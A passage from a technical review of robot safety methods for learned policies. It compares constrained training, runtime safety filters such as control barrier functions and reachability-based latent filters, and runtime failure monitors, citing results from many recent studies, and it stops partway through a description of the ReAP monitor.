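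In a separate racing simulation, the researchers tested directly whether CLIP's danger score rose before collisions. The score was lower in the last 1 to 40 steps before contact than at other times. Even a good warning would have been lost in training, because the algorithm averaged the score over a whole round of 20,000 steps before updating λ, and that average cannot show which step came just before a crash.

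The racing results also show that cost alone can be misleading. In 1,000 test drives, no car completed even the first stage of the track. Across the methods, average cost rose almost in step with the distance driven (correlation 0.98), so the policies that looked safest had mostly just driven less.

These experiments do not rule out foresight in other constrained policies. ShieldVLA's estimate of V, for instance, is an explicit prediction about the future. But fewer constraint violations are not evidence of foresight until somebody has checked whether the robot still does its job, since a household robot can avoid spilling tea by never picking it up. They also need to check whether some signal inside the system changes early enough to leave lead time.

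### Trained policies against runtime filters

*SafeDojo* provides the most direct comparison, testing a runtime filter called AEGIS on the same tasks. AEGIS uses a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of a safe region. The researchers added the filter to the policy trained by imitation alone. The percentages below are averages over 16 tasks, and none of the methods trained on the new layouts.

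| Method | Hit an obstacle, familiar layouts | Hit an obstacle, new layouts | Finished the task, familiar layouts | Finished the task, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.1% | 29.4% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| SafeVLA | 28.8% | 24.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| SafeDojo | 27.3% | 26.3% | 64.5% | 57.0% |
| Imitation plus AEGIS filter | 18.5% | 11.5% | 32.4% | 33.1% |

The filter prevented far more collisions than SafeDojo's training because it can reject a movement towards an obstacle wherever the obstacle is. It halved collisions on familiar layouts and cut them by about three-fifths on new ones, where the training cut them by only a tenth. But the filter does not plan another route to the goal, so the arm often gets stuck. The trained policies finished many more tasks because they can learn detours, though only for arrangements similar to those they practised on.

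Some of the filter's advantage came from runs in which the robot avoided collisions but didn't complete its task. On one familiar layout, where the filtered arm had to put a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, the arm never hit the obstacle but didn't finish the task in any run either. The filter could also increase collisions. When the task was to put orange juice in a basket, they rose from 36% of runs to 60%.

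Tayal and Nambi found a similar pattern with VisionCBF, another filter-based method. It had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five tasks, but also a lower success rate in four of them. In the home navigation task, VisionCBF had a cost of 1.22 and a success rate of 24%, compared with 1.82 and 59% for SafeVLA.

A filter can also run on top of a policy already trained under constraints. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tried this on a Unitree H1 humanoid in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They had trained its walking policy with Constraints as Terminations, which may end a practice run early when the robot breaks a limit, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. On hardware, the policy broke a limit 10.04 times per second without the filter and 0.80 times per second with the better of two versions of it.

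| Limit | Violations per second, trained policy | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 |

Nearly all the violations involved torque, which training had covered along with position, so leaving speed out of training barely affects the comparison. In simulation the policy broke the torque limit 3.14 times per second, about a third as often as on the real machine. One likely reason for the difference is that the mass in the manufacturer's model of the robot was off by more than 8 kilograms, and the researchers could correct it only approximately. The filter measured and compensated for part of that error while the robot walked. It did little to reduce joint speed violations, and the other version of the filter made them slightly more common.

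Exceeding a motor's torque limit is also very different from injuring somebody. When Muraccioli and colleagues commanded a simulated robot to walk dangerously fast using the policy alone, it lasted a median of 2.59 seconds before it exceeded a joint limit or hit itself. The filter prevented all of those violations, but the robot still fell over after about three seconds. The filter therefore protects the robot's joints but not a person standing beside it.

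### Training with the filter switched on

Developers can also run the filter during training, so the policy learns from the filter's corrections. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the filter's work a policy can take over. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, they trained policies with the filter, with a penalty for proposing unsafe movements, with both, or with neither. They ran each policy in 1,000 random test environments.

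| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone became dependent on it. The filter corrected every bad proposal, so training did not discourage the policy from making them, and without the filter it did worse than a policy that had never had one. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement that remained with the filter off. Training with both had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, at 91.7% against 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

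Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in this way, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without a runtime filter. They left the filter out because noisy position estimates make it hard to run one reliably on a real humanoid. These runs show that the approach can work on hardware, but they do not provide a failure rate.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses a filter that predicts, before a four-legged robot carries out a movement, whether the robot could still brake to a stop afterwards without hitting anything. This keeps the robot from reaching a state where it can no longer avoid a collision, which a check of the current distance alone cannot do. On maps like those used in training, the policy failed, by colliding or falling, in 4.9% of runs with the filter off and 0.3% with it on.

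Training had therefore removed most unsafe proposals, and the filter dealt with nearly all the rest. A comparison policy trained with a simpler filter failed in 20.7% of runs without that filter and 8.0% with it. Over 1,000 trips, the simpler filter would prevent about 127 crashes and leave 80, while SAFTER's would prevent 46 and leave three.

SAFTER did worse on unfamiliar maps even with the filter on, so a filter that looks ahead is not enough to make a robot safe in all surroundings. It succeeded in 98.8% of runs when the layout differed slightly from training, 88.6% when the passages were narrower, and 61.4% when the obstacles also had new shapes and tighter gaps. On a real robot, it completed 22 of 30 runs on one course and 23 of 30 on another.

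Training quality also mattered. Cinun and Hu trained a second policy with the same filter but a cruder calculation of how the filter's corrections depended on the policy's proposals. On the hardest map, the second policy succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the first. A filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its rule, so a poor proposal usually leads to a poor correction.

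Penalising interventions had a less obvious effect. SAFTER's standard training includes such a penalty, and Cinun and Hu describe the effect of removing it as mixed, because success fell on the easiest map and rose on the other two. But the combined rate of collisions and falls dropped on all three maps without the penalty, from 1.2% to 0.2%, from 11.4% to 1.8% and from 38.6% to 20.6%. Between 3% and 4% of runs then ended because the robot ran out of time, which is much better than a collision or fall if the robot could hurt somebody.

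The two teams trained their policies for different conditions, which explains why this result seems to contradict the one from Yang and colleagues. A policy that will run without a filter has to learn to avoid the actions a filter would correct, and the penalty teaches it to do so. If the filter will stay on, a policy that avoids triggering it may take worse routes than one that is occasionally corrected. A team should therefore decide whether the filter will stay on in deployment before designing the training.

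### Dividing the work

Training is better suited to preventing failures that depend on how the robot approaches its task. The tea robot can learn to keep the mug level, hold it firmly and choose the route away from the dog. It then makes fewer unsafe proposals that need correcting. Fewer corrections also mean fewer sudden changes of motion, which could themselves spill the tea.

A runtime filter is better for precisely stated limits that must hold on every movement, such as a maximum tilt of the mug or a minimum distance from a person. It can stop a dangerous action that was too rare to affect the average cost in training. It also needs no retraining when the limits change. If a visitor brings a crawling baby, the team can increase the minimum distance that afternoon, whereas a new policy would need more practice and another round of tests.

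Training also affects whether the filter has a safe action to switch to. A policy that has learned to slow down near people will usually leave the filter enough room to stop the robot, but one that rushes past them may leave it no safe action.

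## Checking each action before the robot carries it out

SAFTER's filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop after a proposed movement. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, extends the check from braking to every manoeuvre the robot can make.

### Working backwards from the failure

The method starts with a safety margin like ShieldVLA's, here written h(s), which turns negative once the robot has failed. For a robot hand near a glass, h could be the distance between them. The value of a state is then

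V(s) = min{h(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

so it is the smaller of the margin now and the best value the robot can reach with its next action. The next state's value depends in the same way on the state after it, and so on, which makes V(s) the same worst-moment score that ShieldVLA estimates during training.

Suppose the hand moves 3 centimetres towards the glass in each time step, and braking can shorten each step by at most 1 centimetre compared with the last.

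| Distance now | Distance after each braking step | V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 3, 2, 2 cm | +2 |
| 2 cm | 0, −1, −1 cm | −1 |

One step at full speed takes the hand from the first row to the second. The hand has not touched the glass yet, and h is still +2, but even the hardest braking now ends in a collision. A negative value means the robot has passed the point of no return. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes such a system as "doomed to fail despite the best efforts".

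A filter therefore has to calculate the value of the state that the proposed action would lead to. At 5 centimetres, it would calculate that another step at full speed leads to a state with a value of −1, so it would block that step and brake. The filter uses the same calculation to choose the replacement action, picking the one that leads to the state with the highest value.

A positive value is a weaker result, because it means only that some sequence of actions would avoid the failure, and the robot still has to carry that sequence out. Both results depend on an accurate model of how the robot moves. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) gives a stricter version that assumes the worst disturbance, such as a push or a slippery patch of floor, within stated bounds.

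The exact method requires a lot of computation because it divides the possible states into a grid and calculates V at every point. With 100 points per dimension, a car described by its position and heading needs a million points. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional reachability does not scale beyond a few dimensions.

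### Limiting the speed of approach

A *control barrier function*, the type of rule that AEGIS uses, avoids most of this computation. Engineers choose h themselves, often as the clearance left beyond the margin, and limit how fast it may shrink:

speed of approach ≤ γ × h

where γ is the gain. With 0.3 metres of clearance beyond the margin and a gain of 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second. When the clearance is down to 0.1 metres, the cap is 0.2. A robot that always moves at the cap keeps slowing down and never quite reaches the margin.

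This works only if the measured distance is right. If the camera overestimates the clearance by 0.1 metres, the filter calculates 0.4 metres instead of 0.3 and allows a speed of 0.8 metres per second. It keeps allowing movement until its estimate reaches zero, so the robot stops 0.1 metres inside its margin. If the margin were 0.15 metres, the robot would stop 0.05 metres from the object, but if it were only 0.05 metres, the robot would hit the object.

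The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the rule requires. To follow the cap as it falls from 0.6 metres per second, the robot must slow at γ × 0.6, or 1.2 metres per second each second. The tea robot cannot do that if it limits its braking to 1.0 to avoid a spill. Lowering γ to 1 would solve the problem by capping its speed at 0.3 metres per second, which needs braking of only 0.3. In every state the robot is allowed to reach, at least one available action must satisfy the rule. This requirement partly explains Li's observation that it is hard to design a valid barrier function for a complex robot.

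The case of a person walking towards the robot is difficult for the same reason. At 1.6 metres per second, the person reduces the 0.3 metres of clearance much faster than the rule permits, and the robot could comply only by backing away at 1.0 metre per second. The protective separation distance handles this case better because it accounts for the person's movement from the start.

To apply the rule, the filter solves a small optimisation in every control cycle:

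minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to every barrier limit

where *u* is the velocity the robot will actually use. This is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Suppose the policy proposes moving towards an object at 0.8 metres per second and sideways at 0.5, and the cap is 0.6. The filter reduces the first number to 0.6 and leaves the second alone, because moving sideways does not bring the robot closer. A proposal that already satisfies the limits passes unchanged. The optimisation considers only the current moment, though, which is why the arms filtered by AEGIS often got stuck.

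Reachability filters can be more abrupt. The basic type leaves the policy's actions unchanged until a violation is imminent, then switches completely to the safest action. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) also describes a gentler type, which adjusts the policy's action just enough to keep it safe and has a setting for how strongly to intervene near the boundary. The gentler type is probably safer for a robot carrying a full mug.

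### Keeping a humanoid away from the wrong switch

Operating the wrong switch in an electrical installation could send current into equipment that somebody is repairing. Liu, Hou and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter against this kind of mistake in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (November 2026). A Unitree G1 humanoid with a rigid tool attached to its right wrist stood in front of two wall switches, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled its arms. The filter checked the commands sent to the arms, so in principle it could also check commands from a learned policy.

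1. Before the arm moves, the robot's head camera records the scene for about 30 seconds. Software turns the two switch cabinets and two sections of wall into boxes.
2. The operator selects a target switch. The software removes its box so that the tool can reach it and keeps the other three.
3. About 50 times per second, the filter calculates how far each of the tool's eight corners is from each box. It then finds the joint speeds closest to the operator's command that keep every corner at least 5 centimetres away. The clearance beyond those 5 centimetres may shrink by at most 35% per cycle.
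4. If the tool reaches the boundary and the operator keeps pushing, the arm goes back to its starting position and waits for the operator to authorise further movement.

A limit of 35% per cycle corresponds to a gain of about 17.5 per second. At that gain, a tool one centimetre from the boundary is allowed to approach it at about 17.5 centimetres per second, compared with 2 centimetres per second at the gain in the earlier example. A high gain interferes less with the task but requires an arm that can stop very quickly.

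The operator made 12 attempts from two standing positions, each time trying to work the target switch and then deliberately moving the tool towards the other one. The robot never operated or accidentally touched the wrong switch. It worked the target switch in ten attempts and failed in the other two, where the operator had changed the target to a switch that the tool could not properly reach from where the robot stood.

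Twelve attempts are too few to rule out even a fairly high error rate. There were also no unfiltered attempts on the real robot for comparison, and the switches carried no current.

The margin held almost exactly. The commanded position never came closer than 50.00 millimetres to a box, while the measured position came within 49.04 millimetres, probably because the arm lags slightly behind its commands. Both figures are distances to a box in the scene model, so they would not reveal whether the camera had put the box in the wrong place.

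### Filter timing and frozen arms

At 50 cycles per second, the filter has 20 milliseconds to approve or change each command. The optimisation took about 0.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 2.49. In 71% of the cycles that produced a command, the filter could accept the operator's own command without running the optimisation. Filtering and sending a command took 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds on average.

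The slowest complete cycle took 36.8 milliseconds, and 461 cycles overran the 20-millisecond limit. Liu and colleagues designed the filter so that the arm holds its last approved position when no new command is ready. A slow calculation should therefore delay the arm rather than let it move unchecked.

Of these 158 holds, 148 lasted no more than two cycles, too short to notice. One lasted 61 seconds because the tool had moved past the edge of a box into a position that the geometry software could not handle. Since the arm stayed still, the software kept rejecting the same position until the operator sent the arm back manually. Freezing for a minute does no harm when the arm is beside a switch, but it might if the arm were holding hot tea.

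The standing position also affected how often the filter changed the robot's commands. It changed 8% of them at one position and 27% at the other, where the tool started much closer to the switch it had to avoid. A team that tests a filter from only one convenient position could badly underestimate how often it will interrupt the work.

### What the simulated hand could touch

In a separate simulation, the G1 pressed a button with its index finger, with two other buttons nearby. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of the system with three layouts and three scripted operator inputs, two of which contained deliberate mistakes.

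| Version | Pressed the button and withdrew | Did so safely |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Filter that lets any part of the hand touch the target | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Filter without limits on the direction of movement | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Complete filter | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The unfiltered robot pressed the button every time, but in four runs it also touched something it should not have. The complete filter allowed only the tip of the index finger to touch the button and kept that finger centred while it pressed. A looser rule that let any part of the hand touch the target did not stop the middle finger from pressing against the guard around the button in three runs, with peak forces of 8 to 9.35 newtons.

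The real robot used a simpler filter than the one that scored nine out of nine. Like the second version in the table, this filter removed all protection from the target. Losing that protection matters less for a single rigid tool than for a hand with several fingers, but the perfect score is little evidence of how a real hand would perform.

The simulation also tested the robot with an out-of-date scene map. After the panel moved 30 millimetres sideways, the robot still pressed the button safely. After the panel rotated by 5 degrees, the robot completed all its motions but never pressed the button. It touched nothing it should not have in either case.

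An old map could cause wrong presses as well as missed ones. The filter kept a 60-millimetre margin around the other buttons, twice the distance the panel had moved. A larger shift could put a wrong button where the map shows free space, just as an overestimated clearance lets a robot come to rest inside its margin. The real robot's map cannot change once the operator has confirmed it, so somebody has to notice if the robot or the equipment moves.

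The filter also relies on the operator to choose the right target. If the operator selects the wrong switch, the software removes the protection from the switch that needed it. Liu and colleagues leave checking the target to the operator and the site's switching procedure.

### Failures without simple equations

A switch cabinet can be modelled well enough as a box, but no simple formula describes how sweets slide about inside a soft, open bag. A *latent safety filter* handles failures that depend on such motion by running the reachability test inside a world model. The world model compresses camera images into a set of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change it.

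In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter for a Franka robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles.

1. They recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without spilling, and 150 in which it spilled some of the contents.
2. They trained a world model on the recordings.
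3. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier on them. Its output serves as h.
4. A learning algorithm practised inside the world model to estimate V and find the safest action in each state. This step caused no real spills.
5. While the arm works, the world model predicts the result of each proposed action, 15 times per second. If the predicted value is above 0.3, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the safest action instead.

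The threshold is 0.3 and not zero to allow for delays and errors in the estimate.

In a simulated task, V warned of a failure before the classifier detected it. A robot reaching for a green block pushed the two red blocks beside it hard enough to topple them. V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they were down.

For the real arm, the researchers trained a policy on demonstrations of a person lifting a bag of sweets by the closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. When the bag was open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The worst filtered run lost 24% of the bag, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85%. The filter did not make a second policy, trained on safe lifts, perform worse: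 it dropped a single Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

In the simulated block task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all the other runs. The researchers compared it with a filter that estimates the probability of a failure. Tightening that filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced failures only from 28% to 22%, but raised the share of runs in which the robot neither failed nor finished from 4% to 70%. A team would have to tune such a filter very carefully.

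### What the latent state leaves out

The Skittles filter worked despite changes in appearance. Although it was trained only on red bags on a wooden table, it prevented spills from green and purple bags and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. With one of them, it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to those in training, but the world model had never learned how a stiff bag moves.

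Some information never reaches the filter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state. The filter must then treat them alike, so it will either block a safe action or allow a dangerous one. For example, if the cameras cannot show whether a mug is full, the filter must either treat every mug as full or risk a spill.

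The choice of image encoder therefore matters. Tabbara and colleagues compared five encoders that other researchers had trained on large image collections. Training the encoder further together with the filter led to substantially better collision avoidance than leaving it unchanged.

A latent filter is also tied to the failure it learned to avoid, so avoiding a different failure normally requires a new V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by treating every image in the training data as a possible failure. The user then shows the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid. A Franka arm that sweeps objects across a table can keep them out of one area and later collect them in that same area, without retraining.

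### When the world model imagines a safe future

The world model can also be wrong in a way that makes a dangerous action look safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangular area. The training data contained no runs in which the car entered the area. When the world model predicted such a run, the imagined car jumped out of the area to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car enter the area.

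Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not solve the problem, because the imagined car ends up somewhere perfectly familiar. Their system, UNISafe, checks the step between states instead. In the robot-arm tests, five small networks each predict the next latent state. They tend to agree on steps like those in the training data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The calculation separates this disagreement, *u*, from ordinary randomness in how objects move. The safety margin then becomes

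h_new = min{h, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. If the networks disagree too much, the margin is negative and the step counts as a failure, whatever the world model predicts. Because V looks ahead, the robot also avoids states from which it could not help entering unfamiliar territory.

Seo and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

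| Filter | Finished safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe failed a third less often than the ordinary latent filter but changed about five times as many actions. The version in the last row failed slightly less often still. Its main drawback was that it left many runs unfinished, but a team might reasonably prefer it if a failure could injure somebody.

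The difference was much larger on a real arm playing Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks from a tower. The researchers replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter, compared with 8% with UNISafe. All the towers had nearly the same arrangement of blocks, so the result does not show that UNISafe would protect a tower arranged differently.

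The researchers set ε using recordings held out of training, so that the filter would rarely flag a familiar step. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar steps. The networks can also make the same wrong prediction. UNISafe needs up to 0.1 seconds to compute the latent state and its uncertainty, and a team has to allow for that delay.

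When even the safest action leads to an unfamiliar situation, UNISafe stops the arm so that a person can take over. In the Jenga setup, it kept working when the target block had a new colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### A latent filter on a walking humanoid

Li tested latent filters on a Unitree G1 in November 2026. The filters changed only the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and left its balance to the existing walking controller. Li compared versions that used a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both. With each version, the robot walked the same ten courses with a bin in its way. Li then trained the filters further on 157 recordings of the real robot and repeated the test.

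| Sensors | Collisions before further training | Collisions after | Reached the goal before | Reached the goal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time. The camera version had collided in only 30% of simulated runs, so its performance dropped far more on the real robot than that of the versions with LiDAR. A system that uses a camera has to estimate distance from appearance, which can differ greatly between a simulator and a real room.

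Li also tried using a world model to predict the next state before checking it. After the further training, this prevented one more collision in the camera version and no additional ones in the others. Predicting one step ahead seems to add little for a stationary bin that the LiDAR can measure directly. The results might differ for a hazard that develops over time, such as a spill.

One collision in ten courses is consistent with a true collision rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The distances are more informative. Li had trained the filter to treat anything within 1 metre of an obstacle as a failure, but even with both sensors the robot's closest approach to the centre of the bin averaged 0.68 metres. The robot regularly broke the limit the filter was supposed to enforce, and usually avoided a collision only because the limit was generous.

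## Predicting that the robot's policy is about to fail

A safety filter works only if someone has specified the failure, for example as a distance to an obstacle or a set of labelled images of spilled sweets. This isn't possible for many tasks. A robot folding a shirt might trap a sleeve, pick up two layers instead of one or catch a button in its gripper, and no formula identifies which arrangements of cloth lead to failure. Collecting examples of every failure is not an option either when some, such as a torn blood vessel, would seriously injure someone.

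A runtime monitor compares the current rollout with recordings of earlier ones, often only successful ones, and raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold that the team set in advance. It can therefore react to failures that nobody anticipated. But a high score means only that something is unusual or resembles earlier failures, so the alarm doesn't show whether the robot is about to drop a sock or scald somebody.

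### Erratic behaviour and stalled progress

Later work still uses a distinction that Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024 with Sentinel. Some failures are erratic, meaning that the policy's plans contradict each other from one moment to the next and the arm jerks about. In others, the robot moves smoothly and consistently but makes no progress on the task, as when it keeps pushing at a box lid that has caught on something.

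*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a statistical test of the policy's consistency over time with a vision-language model that judges progress. Neither check needs recordings of failures. A robot that pushes steadily at a jammed lid would pass any consistency test, so the progress check is also needed.

### Signals in the planned actions

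Sentinel's consistency test, STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap. Suppose a policy plans 30 actions, carries out 15 and then plans again. The last 15 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 15 of the new one, so the two should roughly match. Two plans may differ harmlessly if there are two good ways around a cup, so STAC samples a batch of plans each time and measures how far apart successive batches are.

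FIPER, a monitor from 2025, measures how widely the plans sampled at a single moment spread out. It divides the planned hand positions into cells and calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ P(b) log₂ P(b)

where P(b) is the share of plans that fall in cell b. If all the plans fall in one cell, H = 0, and if they spread evenly over four, H = 2.

STAC and FIPER both need many plans, while the robot needs only one. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) timed both methods with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Planning took 67 milliseconds without a monitor and about 224 milliseconds with either method.

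High entropy can also be harmless, since a mug may offer four equally good grips. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, get around this by comparing two policies trained on the same data. Their method works for flow-based policies, which start from random numbers and turn them into a plan in small steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which specifies how the unfinished plan should change next. The monitor gives the same unfinished plan to a second network and calculates

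u = average over the steps of [s/(1 − s)] × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

where v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished plan. A disagreement at s = 0.8 counts 16 times as much as the same disagreement at s = 0.2. If both networks have learned the same four grips, their velocities will be similar. They differ mostly where the training data left the right action open. The second network adds 89 milliseconds to a planning time of 170.

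### Unfamiliar images and harmless novelty

Other monitors check whether the camera images look familiar. FAIL-Detect, from 2025, trains a network to turn the policy's internal summaries of familiar images into ordinary random noise. The network turns summaries of unfamiliar images into noise of an improbable size. FIPER combines its entropy score with a similar check, in which one network learns to imitate another on familiar images and does so badly on unfamiliar ones. These checks add only roughly 10 to 16 milliseconds in the timings by Liu and colleagues.

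Römer and colleagues tested the signals separately on a real FR3 robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, add a bowl to a stack, or place a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. They put unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background and recorded 152 rollouts, 67 of which failed.

| Signal | Failures detected | False alarms in successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two policies | 60% | 13% |
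| Disagreement between successive plans (STAC) | 4% | 17% |
| Entropy of the plans (from FIPER) | 22% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar images (from FAIL-Detect) | 90% | 51% |
| Unfamiliar images (from FIPER) | 98% | 60% |

The image checks interrupted at least half of the rollouts that were going well, because something unfamiliar, such as a pan in the background, rarely prevents the arm from stacking bowls. Comparing two policies was a better compromise, but its 60% failure detection rate is an average of 86% with the plate, 64% with the stack and only 30% with the drawer.

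The figures also depend heavily on the policy, so a signal that worked for one policy may not work for the next. STAC detected almost nothing here, but it detected 94% of failures when Liu and colleagues tried it in simulation on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Their published accuracy implies that it also raised an alarm in 78% of successful rollouts.

Signals from the planned actions also miss problems that the policy doesn't respond to. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, made a needle slip in the gripper of a simulated surgical robot. Neither the entropy of the plans nor the disagreement among three policies detected any of the 20 failures. Similarly, a tea robot could keep planning a consistent route to the sofa while the mug slid out of its hand.

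### Patterns in the policy's internal activations

A neural network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning images into actions. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, trains a small classifier on a VLA's activations to separate failing rollouts from successful ones. The policy computes these numbers anyway, so the check adds almost no time. However, the classifier must learn from recorded failures, which are expensive to collect on a real robot and unacceptable to collect if people could get hurt.

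A single score also doesn't show what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to make the activations readable with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at once.

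The monitor then works as follows.

1. A feature receives a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", if the named fact is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name must also hold in recordings that played no part in choosing it.
2. During a rollout, the monitor records whether each named feature is active, how much of the time it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on and off.
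3. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the failure score, with weights learned from successful and failed rollouts.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row.

In one illustration, the feature for closing the gripper next is active while the feature for being near the bowl is inactive, so the policy is about to close the gripper too early. An engineer can act on this information more easily than on a score alone.

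In simulation, with π0.5, the monitor detected 99% of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successful rollouts. The same kind of monitor applied to the full activations detected 95% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful rollouts. But half the alarms came 10 or more steps after the failure began.

The results on a real arm were much weaker. The robot placed a pot and its lid on a stove, or stacked two cups inside a third. The best of several monitors detected 8 of 11 failures with the stove and 8 of 14 with the cups, with one false alarm among the eight successes in each task. Choosing the best monitor after the test makes the result look better than it is. The main version was not clearly better than guessing. It scored 0.70 for the stove, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.44 to 0.95.

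Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of each failure the monitor could observe. In the OpenVLA simulations, failed rollouts ran until the time limit, and about 65% of their frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after the failure began, so 9% to 14% of the frames came after that point. If that explanation is right, the monitor may be of little use for irreversible failures, because a monitor that has to observe a failure for a long time will usually detect a spill after it has happened. The written explanations were also unreliable, identifying the right failure in three of the eight stove cases the researchers could check.

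### Comparing the images with what the actions should have produced

The monitor by Huang and colleagues can detect a slipping needle because it checks whether the robot's actions had their usual effect. It uses a world model trained only on successful demonstrations. The model takes four earlier images and the next four commanded actions, and calculates how well the image that followed fits what normally happens. If the needle moves while the gripper holds still, the fit is poor, even if each image looks ordinary on its own.

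The researchers tested the monitor on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. Two of the four tasks were simulated. In the other two, a real robot pulled back synthetic tissue or inserted a shunt, a small tube. With the camera on the instrument's wrist, the monitor detected 76 of 80 failures on the real robot and raised no false alarms in 40 successful rollouts. With only 40 successful rollouts, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

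These are the best detection figures of any monitor tested on a real robot in 2026, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures across all four tasks, for example by pushing the tissue or freezing the camera image. The monitor detected 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. Camera position mattered even more. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, the monitor detected only 46% of all failures.

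Removing the commanded actions from the world model's inputs lowered detection with the wrist camera from 95.6% to 83.4%. Triggering the alarm on the spread of the model's predictions, instead of on the difference between the prediction and the image, lowered it to 4.1%. The spread is a poor substitute because the predictions can agree closely with each other and still not match what happens.

This monitor contains a world model, but it scores the effect of actions the robot has already carried out rather than forecasting accidents. Huang and colleagues also count a failure as detected only if an alarm comes at or after the moment the failure began. The mean delay was 0.98 seconds, ranging from 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost the tissue to 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. For a dropped needle it was 0.44 seconds, about the time a mug takes to fall one metre.

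### Scoring an action before the robot carries it out

ReAP (Liu et al., October 2026) adds a forecast. It has a detector for the present and a predictor for the near future.

1. The detector compresses the current camera images and scores how much they resemble those of failed rollouts.
2. The policy proposes its next chunk of actions.
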